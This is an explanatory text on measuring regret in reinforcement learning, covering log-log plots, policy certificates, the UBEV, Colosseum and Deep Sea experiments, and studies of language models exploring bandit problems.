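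Researchers often plot regret with logarithmic scales on both axes to see how fast it grows. If regret is c·K^a, the plot is a straight line with slope a. The slope is therefore 1 for linear growth and 1/2 for √K growth. For logarithmic growth, the slope gradually falls toward zero.

A short run can give the wrong slope on a log-log plot of regret against episodes. Suppose an agent loses a total of 100 in its first 100 episodes and 0.01 in every episode after that. Its regret is 109 after 1,000 episodes and 119 after 2,000, which gives a slope of 0.13. Between one and two million episodes, the slope is 0.99. Regret grows linearly after the first 100 episodes, but the early losses hide this in the short run.

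### When evaluation hides the cost of exploring

Experimenters often switch off exploration when they test an agent. That is reasonable if the agent will stop exploring once people start to use it, but the test then leaves out losses that regret is supposed to include.

To measure regret, the experimenter has to freeze the policy with its random choices included, because switching off exploration can hide mistakes. For example, suppose an agent must choose correctly between two actions 50 times in a row. It has learned the right sequence but still picks an action at random in 5% of steps. On average, half of these random choices are wrong, so the agent completes an episode without a mistake with probability 0.975⁵⁰, or about 28%. With exploration switched off, it succeeds every time.

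Whether an agent is scored during training or in a separate test afterward can affect which settings look best. In a tutorial on ICLR Blogposts, researchers varied how quickly DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of actions with a neural network, phased out its random choices. Phasing them out over the first tenth of training gave the best scores, and longer schedules did worse. The researchers acknowledge that longer schedules might compare better in a separate test after training, because regret also counts the losses from exploring.

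### Limits on the shortfall when no one knows the optimum

Outside a test, no one can calculate the shortfall. Dann, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Certificates*, propose that the algorithm itself should state a limit on it before each episode. An optimistic algorithm already calculates the highest plausible value of the optimal return. From the same data, it can calculate the lowest plausible return of the policy it is about to use. The difference is the *optimality certificate*:

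certificate = (highest plausible optimal return) − (lowest plausible return of π_k).

If the best policy gives at most 9.4 good weeks and the program's policy gives at least 7.9, the certificate is 1.5 weeks, and the true shortfall could be anything from 0 to 1.5. The algorithm also issues a *return certificate*, a range that contains the policy's expected return. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the certificates in an endless run are correct.

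An algorithm could satisfy this condition by always giving the largest possible shortfall as its certificate, so the definition also limits either the sum of the certificates or the number above each tolerance. Since no shortfall exceeds its certificate, a limit on the sum also bounds regret, and a limit on the number above every tolerance gives a uniform-PAC guarantee.

Unlike either kind of bound, certificates give information about individual episodes. Conditions can differ between episodes, as when patients have different medical histories. A program might issue a certificate of half a week for a common type of patient and six weeks for a rare one, and a doctor could then take over the rare patient's treatment. Steier recommends using a policy only when its certificate is below the desired tolerance.

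This rule could be very restrictive. To issue a certificate of one week in a run of ten million patients, using the simple confidence intervals from the UCB-VI proof, the program would need to try every drug its policy uses about a million times in every state and week that matter. Tighter intervals would require fewer tries. A certificate also applies only to the expected return, so a patient can do badly even when the certificate is small.

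### UBEV on random MDPs

Dann and colleagues compared UBEV with older optimistic algorithms on randomly generated MDPs with 5, 50 and 200 states. Each MDP had three actions and episodes of ten steps. From any state, an action usually led to one of a few likely next states. About 85% of rewards were zero and the rest were random numbers between 0 and 1. The algorithms were given the rewards in advance and had up to 10 million episodes to learn the transition probabilities.

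The experiment plotted the expected return of each algorithm's current policy instead of its regret or bad-episode count. On a single MDP, these plots are enough to rank the algorithms by regret but not by bad-episode count.

UBEV learned much faster than a version of UCB-VI that differed from it essentially only in the confidence intervals. The theory suggests this result, since UBEV's intervals don't widen as episodes pass. The plots show one run on one MDP of each size, though Dann and colleagues report similar results with other seeds.

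The comparison of UBEV with MoRmax, Delayed Q-learning and UCFH is harder to interpret because the test used modified versions of those three algorithms. All three collect a fixed amount of data before they update their policies. With the amounts their proofs require, none would have made a single update in 10 million episodes, even with five states. Dann and colleagues therefore divided the required amounts by 1,000 for MoRmax and Delayed Q-learning and by a million for UCFH. The modified versions did learn, but their guarantees no longer applied.

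### Exact regret in Colosseum

Conserva and Rauber (2022), in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, built a larger benchmark called Colosseum, which calculates expected regret exactly. It has 20 MDPs for each of four settings, which are episodic or non-episodic and have either ergodic or communicating transitions. In the *ergodic* MDPs, every policy that assigns one action to each state eventually visits all the states. In the *communicating* ones, the agent can get from any state to any other, but only if it chooses suitable actions.

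Conserva and Rauber picked MDPs that differ in two sources of difficulty, the diameter and the *environmental value norm*, which measures how much the value of the next state can vary by chance. Each algorithm ran for 500,000 steps with 20 seeds. After ten minutes of computing time, an algorithm had to stop learning and keep its best policy so far.

The tests covered UCRL2, PSRL and Q-learning with a bonus for uncertainty. PSRL ("posterior sampling for reinforcement learning") draws a random MDP that fits the data, with more plausible ones more likely to be drawn, and follows the optimal policy for that MDP. The table gives average regret, scaled so that values near 0 are best and values near 1 are worst.

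| Setting | Q-learning | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes, ergodic | 0.81 | 0.30 | not tested |
| Episodes, communicating | 0.83 | 0.35 | not tested |
| Single run, ergodic | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Single run, communicating | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

UCRL2 had higher regret in MDPs with a larger diameter and a larger value norm, as expected from theory. But as with the heating program, the theorem's bound is uninformative for runs this short, so it couldn't be used to predict how well UCRL2 did.

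PSRL did well in tasks with episodes but poorly in single runs, mainly because of the time limit. In single runs, the version with a worst-case guarantee needs so much computing to choose each policy that it often ran out of time before completing a quarter of the steps. Its regret bound is based on steps in the environment and doesn't account for computing time.

Ergodic MDPs were slightly easier on average across the Colosseum benchmark, but in single runs Q-learning did far worse in them than in other MDPs. Colosseum makes an MDP ergodic by sometimes replacing the agent's action with a random one. When the random action is very bad, Q-learning makes a large error in its estimate and needs many more samples to correct it.

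The averages also don't show the large differences in regret between similar tasks. In single runs on communicating MDPs made of connected rooms, UCRL2 had a regret of 0.02 in one MDP and 0.78 in another.

### Deep Sea and its count of failures

Deep Sea is a test of exploration in bsuite, a collection of tasks that Osband and colleagues developed at DeepMind. A diver starts at the top left of an N-by-N grid. At every step the diver sinks one row and moves left or right. Moving right gives a reward of −0.01/N, and moving left gives a reward of 0. A treasure at the bottom right gives a reward of 1, and the diver reaches it only by moving right at every step.

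The best return is 0.99. An agent that follows the small immediate rewards learns to move left, and one that moves at random finds the treasure with probability 1/2^N, which is one in 1,024 for N = 10 and about one in a quadrillion for N = 50. The action that moves the diver right differs from cell to cell, so the agent can't succeed by learning to repeat one action.

Each agent in bsuite gets 10,000 episodes at each size N. A run counts towards the agent's score if the average regret falls below 0.9 in fewer than 2^N episodes. A failed episode has a regret of about 0.99, so the agent has to succeed in roughly one episode out of eleven to get below 0.9.

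The software also records the number of failed episodes. The basic version of the task has no randomness, so if the agent follows fixed actions within an episode, one attempt shows its policy's exact value, and the number of failures equals the number of bad episodes for any tolerance below 0.99. The two counts can differ if the agent makes random choices during an episode. The agent that completes 50 correct moves 28% of the time has a shortfall of about 0.72 in every episode, so at a tolerance of 0.5 every episode is bad, including the successful ones.

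A log in *Efficient Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows why counting bad episodes is useful. With N = 10, the agent missed the treasure in all 50 episodes, so it had 50 bad episodes and a regret of about 49.7. Its total return was −0.246, which is so close to zero that it might not have revealed the failure by itself.

The agent in that log was Bootstrapped DQN, which trains several neural networks on different samples of its experience. It picks one network at the start of each episode and follows it to the end, so it can try a whole sequence of unusual actions. Of the three algorithms that Osband and colleagues compared on Deep Sea, only Bootstrapped DQN solved the large versions. Ordinary DQN did well on basic tasks but very badly on exploration.

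Osband and colleagues also varied the number of networks. Bootstrapped DQN failed on large grids with fewer than ten networks but solved them reliably with ten or more. Thirty did little better than ten. They note that the proven bounds did not predict these results, although earlier experiments had found the same pattern.

A software problem can also raise the count of bad episodes. In a discussion reproduced in Lightrun's *BootDQN+ not matching claimed performance*, a user ran the standard Bootstrapped DQN agent on the smallest grid and got more than 1,024 bad episodes in some runs, worse than random moves would give on average. Osband confirmed the problem in the user's setup but not inside Google, and later attributed it to the version and installation of a software library.

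### How fast does Deep Sea get harder?

Researchers can vary the size of the grid to test how an agent's learning time grows with it. To see whether an agent has solved one size, they can plot its failures against the number of episodes. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) does this for a grid with 30 rows. The line flattens once the agent finds the treasure regularly.

*Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) reports that the number of episodes its agent needed to learn grew roughly with the square of the grid's depth, while the worst-case bound grows with the cube. On a grid 250 rows deep, the agent reached the treasure within a million episodes in 99 of 100 random seeds.

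*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* also compares learning times across grid sizes. It uses "sample complexity" to mean the number of steps before regret reaches a threshold, which is different from the sample complexity of exploration.

Ma and Lee tested EUBRL on Deep Sea with 20 seeds for each problem size. They measured how often each algorithm solved the task and how many episodes it took. Most methods solved the basic version, but PSRL scaled poorly, which surprised them. They suspect PSRL draws a new MDP too often, so it keeps exploring even when it has nearly finished learning. In a harder version with random rewards and movements, EUBRL solved the task in every run when they gave it a prior that encouraged exploration.

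On small tasks, EUBRL's much better bounds made little difference. In Loop, where the agent has to find the more rewarding of two circular routes, EUBRL earned an average of 395 in 1,000 steps and R-MAX earned 394. Loop is deterministic, so trying each action once is enough, but the R-MAX bound also has to cover environments where actions must be tried many times. The gap widened when Ma and Lee added more loops.

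### Language models as bandit players

Researchers have also measured the regret of large language models. They give the model a description of a bandit problem and the results so far, and it outputs its next choice. Its parameters stay fixed, so it can learn only from this text.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in this way with many prompts. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only with a prompt that asked it to reason step by step and gave it a summary of each arm's results instead of the full history. In most other combinations of model and prompt, the model often settled on an inferior arm, as a greedy agent does.

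Average reward was a poor way to detect this because every choice required a new query to the model, so the runs were short and few. In one of their problems, the best of five arms gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. Suppose one agent finds the best arm immediately in half of its runs and never uses it in the rest. Its average regret after 100 rounds is 10. Another agent tries all the arms equally for 60 rounds and then always uses the best one, for an average regret of 9.6. That difference is too small to detect with 20 runs of each agent, but after 1,000 rounds their average regrets would be 100 and 9.6.

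Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore also counted *suffix failures*, runs in which the model never chose the best arm again after a certain round, such as the halfway point. The first agent has a suffix failure in half of its runs, and the second has none. A high rate of suffix failures in short runs suggests that regret will grow linearly in longer ones. They also checked for the opposite problem, in which the model keeps choosing all the arms about equally often.

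*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied tasks with changing rewards and repeated games between models. The researchers compared each model's performance with that of the best fixed action in hindsight. To test for sublinear regret, they fitted a line to the logarithm of regret against the logarithm of time and checked whether its slope was below 1. GPT-4 often passed, but it failed on some simple sequences in which the action with the best record so far tends to do badly next. The researchers proposed training models directly to reduce regret, which does not require examples of optimal actions.

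Later work examined why models explore poorly. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 models to work out which arm the UCB algorithm would choose and then to act. In one test, 87% of the reasoning was correct. But after correct reasoning, the model took the greedy action 58% of the time and chose the arm it had identified only 21% of the time. Training with reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning increased exploration and lowered regret.

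Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) used regret to select training data in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*. Their method has a model play many runs, trains it on those with the lowest regret, and repeats. This improved open models and GPT-4o mini. In a short bandit problem, however, the run with the lowest regret may be one in which the model guessed the best arm on its first try and never explored. Training on many such runs could make a model greedier, so a test of the method should measure suffix failures as well as average regret.
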